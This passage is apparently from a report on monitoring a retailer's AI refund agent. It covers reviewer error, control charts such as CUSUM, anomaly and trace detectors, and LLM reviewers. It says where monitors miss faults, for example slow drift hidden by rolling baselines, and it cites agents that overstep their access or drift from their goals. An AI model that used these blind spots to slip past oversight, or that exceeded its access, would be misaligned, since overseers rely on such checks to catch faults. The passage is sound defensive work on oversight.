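Some traces are too long to read unaided. The failed searches in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 73 messages and 65,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. A language model first suggested where the errors might be, and people then checked its suggestions. This saves time but can bias reviewers toward accepting what the model suggests.

When two people review the same cases, their agreement shows how consistently they apply the standard. The raw percentage can mislead when faults are rare. Two reviewers who each flag a random 3% of cases will agree on 94% of them, almost always because neither flagged the case. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

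κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students used a written rubric to judge whether agents had completed their tasks. Pairs of students agreed on 89% to 99% of traces, depending on the agent, with kappas of 0.77 to 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the level expected from two reviewers judging at random and 1 is perfect agreement.

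Reviewers agree less about where a task went wrong. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators looked for the decisive mistake in each of 110 long coding traces, and in 24 traces no two annotators chose the same step. Even on the remaining 86, a version of kappa for three or more raters was only 0.67. The retailer can therefore trust its reviewers' count of faulty cases more than their explanations of the causes.

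High agreement doesn't prove reviewers are right. Two reviewers who both believe the return window is 60 days will agree with each other and pass every case of Fault C. Beck and colleagues warn that a shared starting point can also inflate agreement. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports kappas of 0.78 to 0.94, but both annotators worked from the same AI-written draft.

### Correcting a fault rate for reviewer error

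If reviewers catch 70% of the cases with Fault C and never flag a sound case, they will report a true rate of 3% as about 2.1%. In 500 cases, they would find 10 or 11 faults instead of 15. Dividing 2.1% by 0.7 recovers the true rate.

If reviewers also flag some sound cases, the correction needs another term. Let p be the true fault rate, r the reviewers' recall and f their false-positive rate. The share of cases they flag, q, consists of real faults and false positives:

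q = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

The table applies it to 500 reviews when the true rate is 3%. The margins of error assume that the retailer knows r and f exactly.

| Recall | False-positive rate | Share of cases flagged | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 3.0% | 3%, give or take 1.5 points |
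| 70% | 0% | 2.1% | 3%, give or take 1.8 points |
| 70% | 1% | 3.1% | 3%, give or take 2.2 points |
| 44% | 10% | 11.0% | 3%, give or take 8.1 points |

In the third row, the uncorrected rate is almost right only because the false positives happen to roughly offset the missed faults. The last row uses figures from *EduPanel* (2026), in which experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly disputed 10% of correct ratings. With reviewers like these, the correction is nearly useless for a fault rate of 3%. If the retailer believed f was 9% when it was 10%, its estimate would rise from 3% to 5.8%. In an unlucky sample, q can fall below f, which makes the estimated fault rate negative.

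The retailer can avoid most of this problem by counting a flagged case only after a second person has confirmed it against the policy. Few false positives then remain, so the retailer only has to divide the count by the recall of the whole process.

A sample with no detected faults is also weaker evidence when reviewers miss some. If they catch 70% of the faults in front of them, 500 reviews that find none rule out fault rates above about 0.86%, compared with 0.6% if they catch every fault. For Fault A, the daily chance that staff open a wrongful refund and recognise it falls from about 5% to 3.4%, so the average wait to find one grows from about 20 days to 29. Reaching a 95% chance of finding one takes 86 days instead of 60. If reviewers recognised only 27% of these refunds, like the players faced with the rarest items, the average wait would be about 74 days.

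### Written standards, second reviewers and seeded faults

A written standard gives reviewers specific things to check. For example, "Does the return window in the message match the policy?" directs them to Fault C, while "Was the reply accurate?" encourages the generic checking that failed in *Looks Fine to Me*. The evidence that this improves detection is mixed. In a small study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants identified 65% of wrong answers when they had a list of requirements and assumptions, compared with 39% when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps. But the two groups had different tasks, and a later test of a combined display found no meaningful gain in accuracy. Workers in Beck and colleagues' study also missed most rule violations, even though they had the rules in front of them.

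In double review, two people independently judge the same case. If each misses 30% of faults and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 9%. But some faults are hard for everyone, so two reviewers can both miss more than that. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports that, in one condition, people shown the same displays twice missed the same kind of target both times in 12.8% of cases, when unrelated misses would have given 6.8%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments on paired searchers have had mixed results on whether a second person reduces the rare-target effect.

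Double review is also a poor way to look for Fault A on a fixed budget. The retailer's $2,000 a day pays for 500 single reviews or 250 double ones. At 70% recall, the single reviews are equivalent to 350 perfect ones. The double reviews are equivalent to at most 228, because reviewers open half as many cases.

Having a second reviewer read part of the sample helps measure how many faults reviewers miss. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, a second annotator independently judged 30% of the traces from three agents, and a third person settled disagreements. The overlap between two reviewers' findings can also be used to estimate how many faults both missed. If each finds 14 faults and ten are the same, the estimated total is 14 × 14 / 10, or about 20, of which they have found 18. The true total will be higher if both tend to overlook the same faults.

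Another way to measure recall is to plant known faults among the real cases. Becker and colleagues describe how airport security does this with threat image projection, which inserts a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test, and one whose monthly score falls too low has to take remedial training.

Planted targets can also help people find real ones. Becker and colleagues had students look for a rare letter among similar shapes and added extra displays that always contained a target, with feedback after each answer. In one experiment, the share of real targets found rose from 68% to 76%, with no significant increase in false alarms. In another, students searched for two letters but the extra displays contained only one of them, and students improved only at finding that letter. Seeding third refunds may therefore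 help reviewers notice Fault A without helping them notice a wrong return window or a fault that nobody has thought of.

Other attempts to improve detection have been less successful. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tested seven changes, including pairing searchers and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over double screening.

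The retailer could make seeded cases without moving any money by copying finished traces and changing one detail, such as "30 days" to "60 days" in a message. Adding 25 a day would cost $100 a day. One day's results would measure recall only to within about 18 percentage points, but 20 days' results would narrow that to about four. Staff would have to leave the seeded cases out of the fault rate and track recall separately for each kind of fault.

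Seeding many cases may make reviewers more alert than they would otherwise be. When 25 of 525 cases are seeded, at least one case in 21 contains a fault. Evans and colleagues spread their 100 seeded cases over nine months to avoid this effect. If a retailer seeds heavily for a month and then stops, its reviewers will probably miss more faults afterwards than the month's score suggests.

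## How does software spot abnormal patterns in counts and transactions?

People who review single cases cannot find Fault B, the rise in hourly refund totals, but software can calculate those totals every hour from the traces. It compares each new total with the usual figure for that hour and raises an alarm if the gap is very large or persists.

### From log to score

Someone first has to choose what to measure. *Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, separates performance measures, such as response times, from behavioural ones, such as how often an agent uses each tool. AWS recommends tracking both, because gradual changes tend to appear first in behaviour. The retailer might start with these five measures.

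| Hourly measure | A change it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Total refunds | The agent pays too much or too often |
| Tool calls per case | The agent repeats steps or skips the policy lookup |
| Payment-tool error rate | The tool has started returning dates in another format |
| Share of cases handed to staff | A new prompt has made the agent too cautious |
| Model cost per case | The agent gets stuck in loops |

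Raw counts rise and fall with the amount of business. Zhang and Esposito (2026, *Reliability of AI Agents*) studied an agent whose weekly volume of job interviews nearly doubled between March and September 2026. A detector that counted failed interviews would have flagged the growth. Dividing by the number of cases removes this problem but can hide others. If fraudsters discover that the retailer's agent grants refunds easily and open thousands of new cases, the average refund per case may not change. The retailer could instead compare its refund total with the value of orders delivered in the previous 30 days.

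The next step is the baseline. AWS suggests collecting two to four weeks of data for each agent. The simplest way to allow for time of day is to calculate a separate average μ and standard deviation σ for each of the 168 hours in a week. Each new total x then gets a score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Suppose the retailer normally refunds $82,000 between noon and 1 p.m., with a standard deviation of $5,000, and $30,000 between 4 and 5 a.m., with a standard deviation of $3,000. A total of $80,000 would be 0.4 standard deviations below normal in the noon hour but 16.7 above normal in the 4 a.m. hour.

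Four weeks of data contain only four Tuesdays, so an average for Tuesday at noon is uncertain by half a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, this error alone puts them outside ±3 about once every 137 hours instead of once every 370. The retailer can reduce the error by estimating one daily pattern and one adjustment for each day of the week, which takes about 30 numbers instead of 168. False alarms then occur about once every 300 hours. This method assumes that Saturdays have the same daily pattern as Tuesdays, only higher or lower.

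Four weeks of data from October also don't show how many returns to expect after Christmas. For that, the retailer needs to use last year's figures or compare returns with recent deliveries.

### Three control charts

A control chart plots such scores over time and sets limits that trigger an alarm. Walter Shewhart devised the first one at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. It uses only the latest score, zₜ, and usually sets the limits at three standard deviations:

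alarm if |zₜ| > 3

If hourly scores are independent and follow a bell curve, a normal hour has a 0.27% chance of crossing these limits, which means a false alarm every 370 hours on average, or about every 15 days. Fault B raises the average score from 0 to 1. Each hour then has a 2.3% chance of crossing the upper limit, so the average wait for an alarm is 44 hours, but one time in ten the wait is more than 100 hours.

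The chart is slow because it ignores everything before the latest hour. Ten moderately high hours in a row are much stronger evidence than one, and two other charts make use of that. The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) blends each new score with the previous average:

Eₜ = λzₜ + (1 − λ)Eₜ₋₁

alarm if |Eₜ| > L × √(λ / (2 − λ))

With λ = 0.2, the latest hour has a weight of 20%, the hour before it 16%, the one before that 12.8%, and so on. L sets the width of the limits. At L = 2.938, the alarm goes off when the average passes ±0.98.

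The cumulative sum chart (CUSUM), which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the scores after subtracting an allowance k from each, and never lets the sum fall below zero:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

alarm if Cₜ > h

In normal hours, the allowance k pulls the sum back towards zero. A lasting rise of more than k makes the sum climb. A second sum detects falls in the same way. Bourazas (2026) explains in the university course *Statistical Process Control* that k should be half the shift the user wants to detect. For a shift of one standard deviation, k is 0.5, and a common choice for the alarm threshold h is 5.

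The table follows an invented run of ten hours after the update that caused Fault B.

| Hour after update | Score z | EWMA (limit 0.98) | CUSUM (limit 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.42 | 1.2 |
| 3 | −0.4 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.46 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 0.79 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.71 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 0.91 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 4.8 |
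| 10 | 1.9 | 1.14 | 6.2 |

The highest score is 2.1, so Shewhart's chart raises no alarm, but the other two both do in hour 10. The CUSUM also helps staff find the cause, because the change probably began just after the sum was last at zero, which here points to the hour of the update. The size of the change is roughly k plus the sum's average hourly rise since then, or 0.5 + 6.2/10 = 1.12 standard deviations.

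*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the average number of observations before each chart raises an alarm. For the retailer, each observation covers one hour.

| Size of shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart, limits ±3 | EWMA, λ = 0.2 | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 40 | 38 |
| 1 (Fault B) | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
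| 2 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects Fault B about four times as fast as Shewhart's three-sigma chart and raises fewer false alarms. If the standard deviation averages $5,000 over the day, Fault B costs the retailer an extra $5,000 an hour, or $120,000 a day. On average, the retailer loses about $52,000 before the CUSUM raises an alarm and $220,000 before Shewhart's chart does. Shewhart's chart is slightly faster for shifts of three standard deviations or more, so many users run both.

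Fault A, at $200 a day, is far too small for any of them.

### Setting the threshold

Raising h makes false alarms much rarer and detection only a little slower. Bourazas gives an approximation by David Siegmund for the average time to a false alarm when a chart looks for rises only:

(e^(2k(h + 1.166)) − 2k(h + 1.166) − 1) / (2k²)

A chart that also detects falls averages about half as long between false alarms. With k = 0.5, raising h from 5 to 8 increases that average from 19 days to about 13 months. The same formula, with k reduced by the size of the shift, gives the detection delay, which grows only from 10 hours to 16. For a retailer that loses $5,000 an hour to Fault B, the six extra hours cost about $30,000 per fault. Whether 18 fewer false alarms a year justify that cost depends on how often real shifts occur and how long staff spend on each alarm.

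A simpler method, which needs only a spreadsheet, is to apply Shewhart's limits to daily totals instead of hourly ones. If the hours are independent, random variation partly cancels out over a day, and Fault B shifts the daily total by nearly five standard deviations. The chart would then detect the fault after about 27 hours on average, with one false alarm a year. That is slower than a CUSUM with h = 8.

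Counts from consecutive hours are seldom independent. A delivery strike or a sale can keep refunds high all afternoon, and a CUSUM adds up those hours as if they were independent. In an example from Bourazas, moderate correlation between neighbouring observations cuts the average time to a false alarm from 200 observations to 38. The usual remedy is to forecast each hour from the hours before it and chart the forecast errors. If the forecast adapts too quickly, however, it also predicts the fault, and the chart can miss it.

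Rare events need a different allowance because their counts don't follow a bell curve. If payment-tool errors normally average λ₀ an hour and the retailer wants to detect a rise to λ₁, the CUSUM adds up the hourly counts after subtracting

k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / (ln λ₁ − ln λ₀)

To detect a rise from two errors an hour to four, k is about 2.9.

The data used to set a threshold must also resemble the data it will be applied to. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) simulated a detector that compares the average of 100 recent cases with a baseline of 500. When they set its threshold by comparing two groups of 250 baseline cases, the detector flagged about 90% of the sound agents in their highest risk tier instead of the intended 5%, because an average of 100 cases varies more than an average of 250. A retailer would make the same mistake if it set limits for the average refund using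 busy noon hours and applied them at four in the morning, when there are fewer refunds to average.

The retailer can make the chart temporarily more sensitive after a known change. Starting the CUSUM at 2.5 instead of zero when an update goes live cuts the average delay in detecting Fault B from 10.4 hours to 6.4, according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. The average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 hours to 430.

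### What quickest-detection theory proves

A branch of statistics called quickest change detection asks how fast any rule can react when it may raise false alarms only so often. Gary Lorden gave the problem its best-known form in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971). Suppose that the scores follow one probability distribution, f₀, until an unknown hour ν, and another, f₁, from then on. Let T be the hour of the alarm. Lorden measured false alarms by the average of T when no change ever happens, and required it to be at least some value γ. The delay he wanted to minimise was the worst average delay:

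the largest possible value of E[(T − ν)⁺ | scores before ν]

"Largest" means the largest value over every possible starting hour and every possible run of scores before it, including runs that leave the chart least sensitive. The ⁺ means that an alarm before the change counts as zero delay.

Lorden proved that CUSUM comes as close as possible to the minimum when γ is very large (Xie, Zou and colleagues, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, 2021). In 1986 George Moustakides proved that a slightly modified CUSUM achieves the minimum exactly for every γ. The general form of the chart adds up ln(f₁/f₀), the logarithm of how much more likely each score is after the change than before it. For bell curves that differ by a shift δ, this equals δ(zₜ − δ/2), which is why the allowance k is half the shift.

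The theory also shows how false alarms trade off against delay. When γ is large, the smallest possible delay is about

ln γ / D

D is the average of ln(f₁/f₀) after the change. For a shift of δ standard deviations, D equals δ²/2, so a shift half as large takes about four times as long to detect. Doubling the average time between false alarms adds only about 1.4 hours to the delay for Fault B.

The proof assumes that scores are independent, that the user knows both distributions and that the change is permanent. The retailer can estimate f₀ from its records, but it doesn't know f₁ until the fault has happened. For correlated data, *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes weaker results, which hold only in the limit as false alarms become very rare. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) says that Lorden's criterion may not suit short-lived changes. If the agent pays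 every refund twice for two hours and then recovers, an alarm in hour ten comes too late, even if the average delay is the best possible. Xie and colleagues report that Shewhart's chart is optimal for catching a change in the hour it begins.

The theorem also compares only rules applied to the same series of numbers. Suppose all of Fault B's extra $5,000 an hour goes to furniture refunds, whose hourly total has a standard deviation of $1,000. On a chart of furniture refunds alone, the shift is five standard deviations, and even Shewhart's chart detects it within about an hour. Choosing a better measure can therefore speed up detection more than choosing a better chart, although each added chart produces false alarms of its own.

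### Finding odd cases across several measures

A control chart follows one measure at a time, but a refund has many properties, such as its amount, the age of the customer's account and the number of earlier refunds on the order. *Isolation Forest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2008) introduced a widely used method for finding cases that are unusual in any of these properties. The method measures how easily random cuts separate a case from the others, whereas most earlier detectors built a profile of normal cases and flagged whatever did not fit.

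The algorithm takes a sample of cases, picks a measure at random and splits the sample at a random point between that measure's lowest and highest values. It keeps splitting each part in the same way until every case is alone or the tree reaches a size limit. Because anomalies are "few and different", as Liu and colleagues put it, a few splits usually isolate them.

A sample of four refunds with two measures is small enough to work out exactly.

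| Amount | Refunds on this order | Average cuts needed to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 1 | 2.1 |
| $30 | 1 | 2.8 |
| $40 | 1 | 2.3 |
| $35 | 3 | 1.7 |

Half of the time, the first cut is on the number of refunds, and any cut between one and three immediately isolates the last case, even though its amount is unremarkable. The $30 refund takes longest to isolate because it has neighbours on both sides.

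One tree depends heavily on chance, so the method averages over many. Weka's *IsolationForest*, a standard implementation, by default builds 100 trees from samples of 256 cases each. The average number of cuts, H, then becomes a score:

s = 2^(−H/c)

Here c is the average number of cuts for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 cases. A typical case scores about 0.5, and scores closer to 1 indicate an anomaly. The method needs no labelled faults, but someone has to choose the score above which staff look at a case.

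With these default settings, the forest would be poor at detecting Fault A. About 2% of the retailer's cases involve an order that already had a refund, so a sample of 256 includes about five of them. But 97% of samples would include none of the five wrongful refunds. If those are the only third refunds of the day, most trees are built from samples with no order refunded more than twice, so they score a third refund the same as a second. The wrongful refunds are then hard to pick out from the 1,000 repeat refunds, most of which are sound. If the retailer builds a separate forest from those 1,000 cases, about three-quarters of the trees include at least one wrongful refund and can isolate it.

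Irrelevant measures also weaken the method. Half of the first cuts fall on the number of refunds when there are two measures, but only one in 20 does when there are 20.

Many measures that suit such a detector come from payment-card monitoring. Chandola and colleagues' survey describes detecting card fraud by comparing a payment with the cardholder's own history or with other payments at the same location. The retailer can likewise compare a refund with the customer's past refunds or with other refunds for the same product. Card issuers also run "velocity checks", which count events in a short period, such as payments on one card within an hour. The retailer can similarly count refunds per order, customer or delivery address over the past 30 days.

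The comparison with card fraud is imperfect. A stolen card changes the pattern of one account, while a faulty prompt can change every customer's case slightly, so that no customer's history looks odd. Card issuers also get a steady supply of confirmed fraud to learn from because cardholders dispute payments they did not make, but the retailer has no similar supply of confirmed overpaid refunds.

### Frozen and rolling baselines

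All of these methods depend on the baseline, but what is normal changes over time. According to AWS, a baseline frozen at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous". If refunds rise by 6% because sales have grown by 6%, a chart with a frozen baseline will raise the same alarm as for Fault B. AWS therefore recommends a rolling baseline, which drops old data as new data arrive. It suggests weekly windows for agents that developers are still changing, and monthly or longer windows for stable agents.

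Some second-hand evidence supports this. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Shukla in which monitors with adaptive baselines detected drifting goals, cost spikes and two other problems faster than monitors with fixed thresholds did.

A rolling baseline can hide a fault that grows slowly, however. Suppose the agent's hourly refunds rise by a tenth of a standard deviation each week. The average of the past seven days lags the current level by about three and a half days, so the gap stays at 0.05 standard deviations. By Siegmund's formula, a CUSUM would raise an alarm about every 18 days, compared with every 19 or 20 for a sound agent. After ten weeks the retailer is losing $120,000 a day, as much as with Fault B, but the chart looks almost normal. With a frozen baseline the gap keeps growing, and the CUSUM would probably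 raise an alarm within the first month.

*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) tested detectors on a simulated agent whose behaviour drifted. The agent at first chose low-risk tools 75% of the time, but from step 50 that share fell steadily towards 15%. It never broke a hard rule, so a rule-based check found nothing in all 300 steps. The score from a detector with a rolling baseline, which updates with recent behaviour, peaked at 0.388 around step 261 and then fell to 0.270, although the drift continued. The score from a detector with a frozen baseline was still rising when the simulation ended, at 0.217.

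The result illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence about real agents. The main experiments drew tool choices from preset probabilities, without a language model, and used a single random seed. Fernandez also designed the frozen detector. The two scores use different scales, so the simulation does not show which detector would raise an alarm first. The frozen detector's score passed its threshold of 0.20 about 200 steps after the drift began.

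A change of model is a more abrupt problem, and its effects have been measured on real runs. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a CUSUM detector that reads measurements from each step of an agent's task, such as response time and tool errors. When Dubey set it up on one small open model and used it on another with the same tasks, it ranked failed runs above healthy ones no better than chance and flagged 75% of the healthy runs. With a new baseline from the second model, it ranked them correctly about 89% of the time. A smaller change did less harm in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), where making a model's outputs more random lowered the same measure of accuracy from 82% to 79%, and a new baseline raised it to 81%.

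Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend an agent after every change of model version until it has a new baseline. That would be expensive for the retailer if collecting a baseline takes two to four weeks. The retailer could instead send a random tenth of its cases to the new version and the rest to the old one. Both versions would then face the same customers, sales and holidays, so any difference too large to be chance must come from the update. This works only for updates that the retailer controls, and Zhang and Esposito point out that a vendor can change a model without changing its name. In their study, human ratings of the interviewing agent also shifted between recorded updates. They estimate that after about five weeks, the uncertainty in an old evaluation was as large as the biggest change they saw at any update, although this figure is imprecise and rests on a few sudden shifts.

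The retailer could also keep both a rolling baseline, to catch sudden changes such as Fault B, and a frozen one from a period that staff had checked, to catch slow changes. Staff would update the frozen baseline only after finding a legitimate reason why recent figures differ from it, such as higher sales. They should also exclude hours with an unresolved alarm from the rolling baseline, or an unfixed fault will count as normal within a few weeks.

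### Why Fault C does not show up

None of these methods detects Fault C, in which 3% of replies give the wrong return window. The agent looks up the same order and policy, pays the same refund and sends a message of the same length, but writes "60" instead of "30". Refund totals, tool calls, errors and costs don't change, so an isolation forest built on those measures can't separate the faulty replies from the correct ones.

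A control chart of the wrong replies themselves would raise no alarm either, because their rate is steady. Factory engineers would call the agent "in control", since its results vary only as they usually do, but they wouldn't call it "capable", because those results aren't good enough.

Even if Fault C had begun with last week's update, the measures would not reveal it at once. The first sign might come more than a month later, as an increase in requests to return goods after the 30-day limit. Narayanan and Nagaraj give a similar hypothetical example, in which an agent keeps approving 73% of credit applications but for different reasons than before.

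Experiments with agents have had similar results. On agent traces compiled by other researchers, Dubey's detector flagged 51% of the cases in which an agent used more access than it should have, but only 4% of those with inaccurate information. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a program that withheld an agent's answer after repeated tool errors or when the answer contained a number not found in any tool result. On three open models, 30% to 45% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 43% to 55% of all answers, so withholding answers at random would have worked at least as well.

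The retailer could write a rule that flags any reply with a return window other than 30 days. This rule would catch Fault C on the first day, but only if somebody had anticipated that mistake.

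## Can software judge a whole sequence of agent actions?

Counts and totals don't show the order of an agent's actions or how one action depends on another. Three invented refund cases at the retailer, all for the same $38 kettle, illustrate this.

| | Sound case | Payment before the check | Payment against the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Look up the order: delivered 9 days ago | Look up the order: delivered 45 days ago | Look up the order: delivered 45 days ago |
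| Step 2 | Look up the policy: 30 days | Refund $38 | Look up the policy: 30 days |
| Step 3 | Refund $38 | Look up the policy: 30 days | Refund $38 |

All three cases have the same tool calls and amount, with no errors, and the agent takes each step thousands of times a day. Software can detect the payment made before the check if it knows the usual order of tool calls. To detect the payment that broke the policy, it also has to compare the delivery date with the policy.

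### Profiles of the usual order

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns an agent's usual sequences of actions from past traces. It needs only the tool calls, their inputs and results, and their order. A gateway can record all of this without access to the agent's prompt or reasoning.

The detector assigns each tool a level based on how early in a task it can appear. Tools that appear in either order share a level. The detector then cuts each trace into short units that run from one level to the next, such as order lookup, policy lookup, refund. A language model summarises the conditions under which each unit occurs. In the refund example, the condition might be "delivered within 30 days".

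When a new trace arrives, the detector checks whether each unit has appeared before. This would catch the payment made before the check. If the units are familiar, a language model compares the trace with the usual conditions, which should catch the payment that broke the policy.

The team tested the detector on two simulated agents, one that directs patients to clinic departments and one that handles company purchases. For each, they generated 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces came from requests outside the agent's job or from malicious tool responses. The other half followed a familiar sequence but with the wrong contents, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. Judging from the published accuracy figures, about half of the traces in the test were abnormal.

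With DeepSeek-V3, recall was 96% and precision 97% for the clinic agent, and both were 93% for the purchasing agent. When the same model read the traces without a profile, its precision was similar, but its recall was only 78% and 76%. The choice of model also matters. With the smaller Gemma 3 27B, precision fell to 72% for the clinic agent and recall fell to 71% for the purchasing agent. Liu, Ruan and colleagues do not report how fast the method runs, but it must take far more computation than a control chart because comparing conditions requires a language model.

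In another trial, inside a technology company, the detector checked the work of an agent that looks for security flaws in software. Testers deliberately disrupted the agent's work, for example by making it write its report before running a required check. The detector found 132 of 140 altered sequences, but there is no count of false alarms for this trial.

New traces can add permitted sequences to a profile of this kind but never remove any. If the retailer's past traces include a few payments made before the check, the detector will accept that sequence. It also can't find Fault C, the wrong return window, because that error is in the message to the customer, which is not a tool call and so isn't read by the detector.

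The retailer can write checks directly for rules it already knows, such as that the agent looked up the policy before every refund and that the delivery date was within the limit. Dubey tested similar checks, which recompute an agent's stated total from the tool results and confirm that the agent made every required call. They caught 96% of failures and flagged none of 63 sound runs. A statistical detector caught 54% of the same failures and wrongly flagged 17% of sound runs. By the rule of three, the checks' true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 5%.

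### Trained sequence models

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) uses a recurrent autoencoder. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. A recurrent one reads the steps in order and updates its summary after each step. Because this network was trained only on sound sequences, it rebuilds similar ones well and unusual ones badly.

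A sequence can be well formed and still be wrong for the task. A second small network therefore compresses the task description into 128 numbers. Training moves these close to the numbers for the correct sequence and away from those for other tasks. The networks learn by minimising a weighted sum of two errors:

total error = matching error + 0.5 × rebuilding error

The detector works better with both parts than with either alone. Its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, was 0.82 with matching alone, 0.75 with rebuilding alone and 0.92 with both.

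Advani trained the detector on 5,752 sound sequences from two public collections, then used GPT-5 to insert one to three wrong steps into each of 836 other sequences. For instance, GPT-5 added a search for new apps to a list of tasks for a phone company. The test also included 1,000 sound sequences, so 46% of the test sequences were faulty. Recall was 91% and precision 94%, which implies that the detector flagged about 5% of the sound sequences.

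It took 32 milliseconds per sequence on a graphics processor and 161 on an ordinary processor. The retailer could check a day's 50,000 cases in about half an hour on the first, or a little over two hours on the second. An isolation forest needed less than a millisecond per sequence, but its precision was 43%, slightly worse than flagging sequences at random. It averaged each sequence's steps, which loses their order and makes a single odd step harder to detect.

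The autoencoder does worse on long sequences because its summary has a fixed size. F1 fell from 0.96 for sequences of two to five steps to 0.87 for those of eleven or more. The examples also contain only commands or tool calls, not their results. A detector trained on such data could flag a missing policy lookup, but it couldn't take into account that the kettle arrived 45 days ago.

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on both faulty and sound traces. They adapted a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to read an agent's trace at regular intervals, decide whether anything is wrong and name the first wrong step. The agent can then return to the point before the error instead of starting again. For the refund agent, going back would help only if the detector ran before the payment.

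The team created each fault by changing one step in a correct trace and having a language model write the rest so that it followed from the error. About a third of the faults made the task fail, and another third wasted steps. In the others, the agent carried on although the task was finished or impossible. The team paired each of the 31,742 faulty traces with its original, so half of the test set was faulty. Recall was 82% and precision was 83%. The team did not report speed.

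The detector identified the exact step and the error in it 54% of the time. Untrained models of up to 8 billion parameters did so less than 10% of the time, but the comparison included no large models. When the team left one type of task out of the training data, the detector recognised faulty traces of that type almost as well as before, but its success at locating the error fell from 53% to 38%.

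Scores for locating errors can be misleading. In preliminary tests, models scored about 71.5% by guessing the step number without identifying the error, so Liu, Zhang and colleagues also required them to describe the error. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* reports that, on its data, always choosing the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time.

### LLM reviewers that read the whole trace

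An LLM reviewer usually needs no special training. Software puts the trace, the written standard and instructions into a prompt, and the model returns a verdict, often with a score and a reason. Taylor and colleagues say language models now commonly review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both.

Because the model reads the text, it can compare the "60 days" in a message with the "30 days" in the policy result, so it could find Fault C even if nobody had anticipated that mistake. It could also find Fault A, the five wrongful refunds a day, if the trace included each order's refund history. It would still miss Fault B, the rise in hourly totals.

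In Advani's test with inserted steps, Gemini 1.5 Flash had a recall of 98% and a precision of 93%, slightly better overall than the autoencoder. Three commercial models took between 0.56 and 0.74 seconds per sequence. At that speed, a model would need eight to ten hours to read 50,000 cases one after another, but the retailer could run many reviews at once. Longer traces would take more time and cost more.

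LLM reviewers have done much worse in other tests. Dubey ran real agents, planted failures in their work and had Gemini 2.5 Flash review a sample of 161 prompts. Gemini caught 55% of the failures and wrongly flagged 5% of sound cases. It caught every case where the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those where the agent had accepted corrupted content. A statistical detector caught all the corrupted-content cases, so using both methods would catch more failures than using either alone.

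*Structural Baselines* used failures that occurred naturally. Its customer-service agents for an airline and a shop sometimes stopped before finishing the task, but raised no error and replied fluently. An LLM reviewer based on a Mistral model called 99% of runs failures, and its confidence scores ranked failed runs above successful ones no better than chance. This is probably because a successful run can end with the same polite hand-off to staff as a failed one. *Structural Baselines* also cites another study by Advani that tested five models with five kinds of prompt. None of the 25 combinations ranked a failed run above a successful one more than 65% of the time.

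These reviewers were small or older models, and the best models of late 2026 would probably do better at a higher price. But a stronger model would still need evidence of the outcome. For example, it would have to guess whether a refund reached the customer if the trace didn't show it.

An LLM reviewer doesn't have to read everything. *Agentic Monitoring* (Congdon, 2026) describes a prototype that watches software systems after each change. Congdon found that it worked better when an agent wrote a monitoring plan for ordinary software to run than when the agent did all the monitoring itself. The signals were cleaner, and the agent processed far less text. Congdon also quotes Anthropic engineers who assign a copy of their model to watch each component of a system they built, and who say it detects subtle problems that their fixed alerts miss. Both accounts are practitioners' impressions, and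 they concern the monitoring of software systems rather than the conduct of agents.

The retailer could use the same division of labour. An LLM reviewer could read 500 random traces, detect Fault C and propose a rule that compares the return window in each message with the policy. Once staff approved the rule, ordinary software could apply it to all 50,000 cases at almost no cost.

### Probes inside the model

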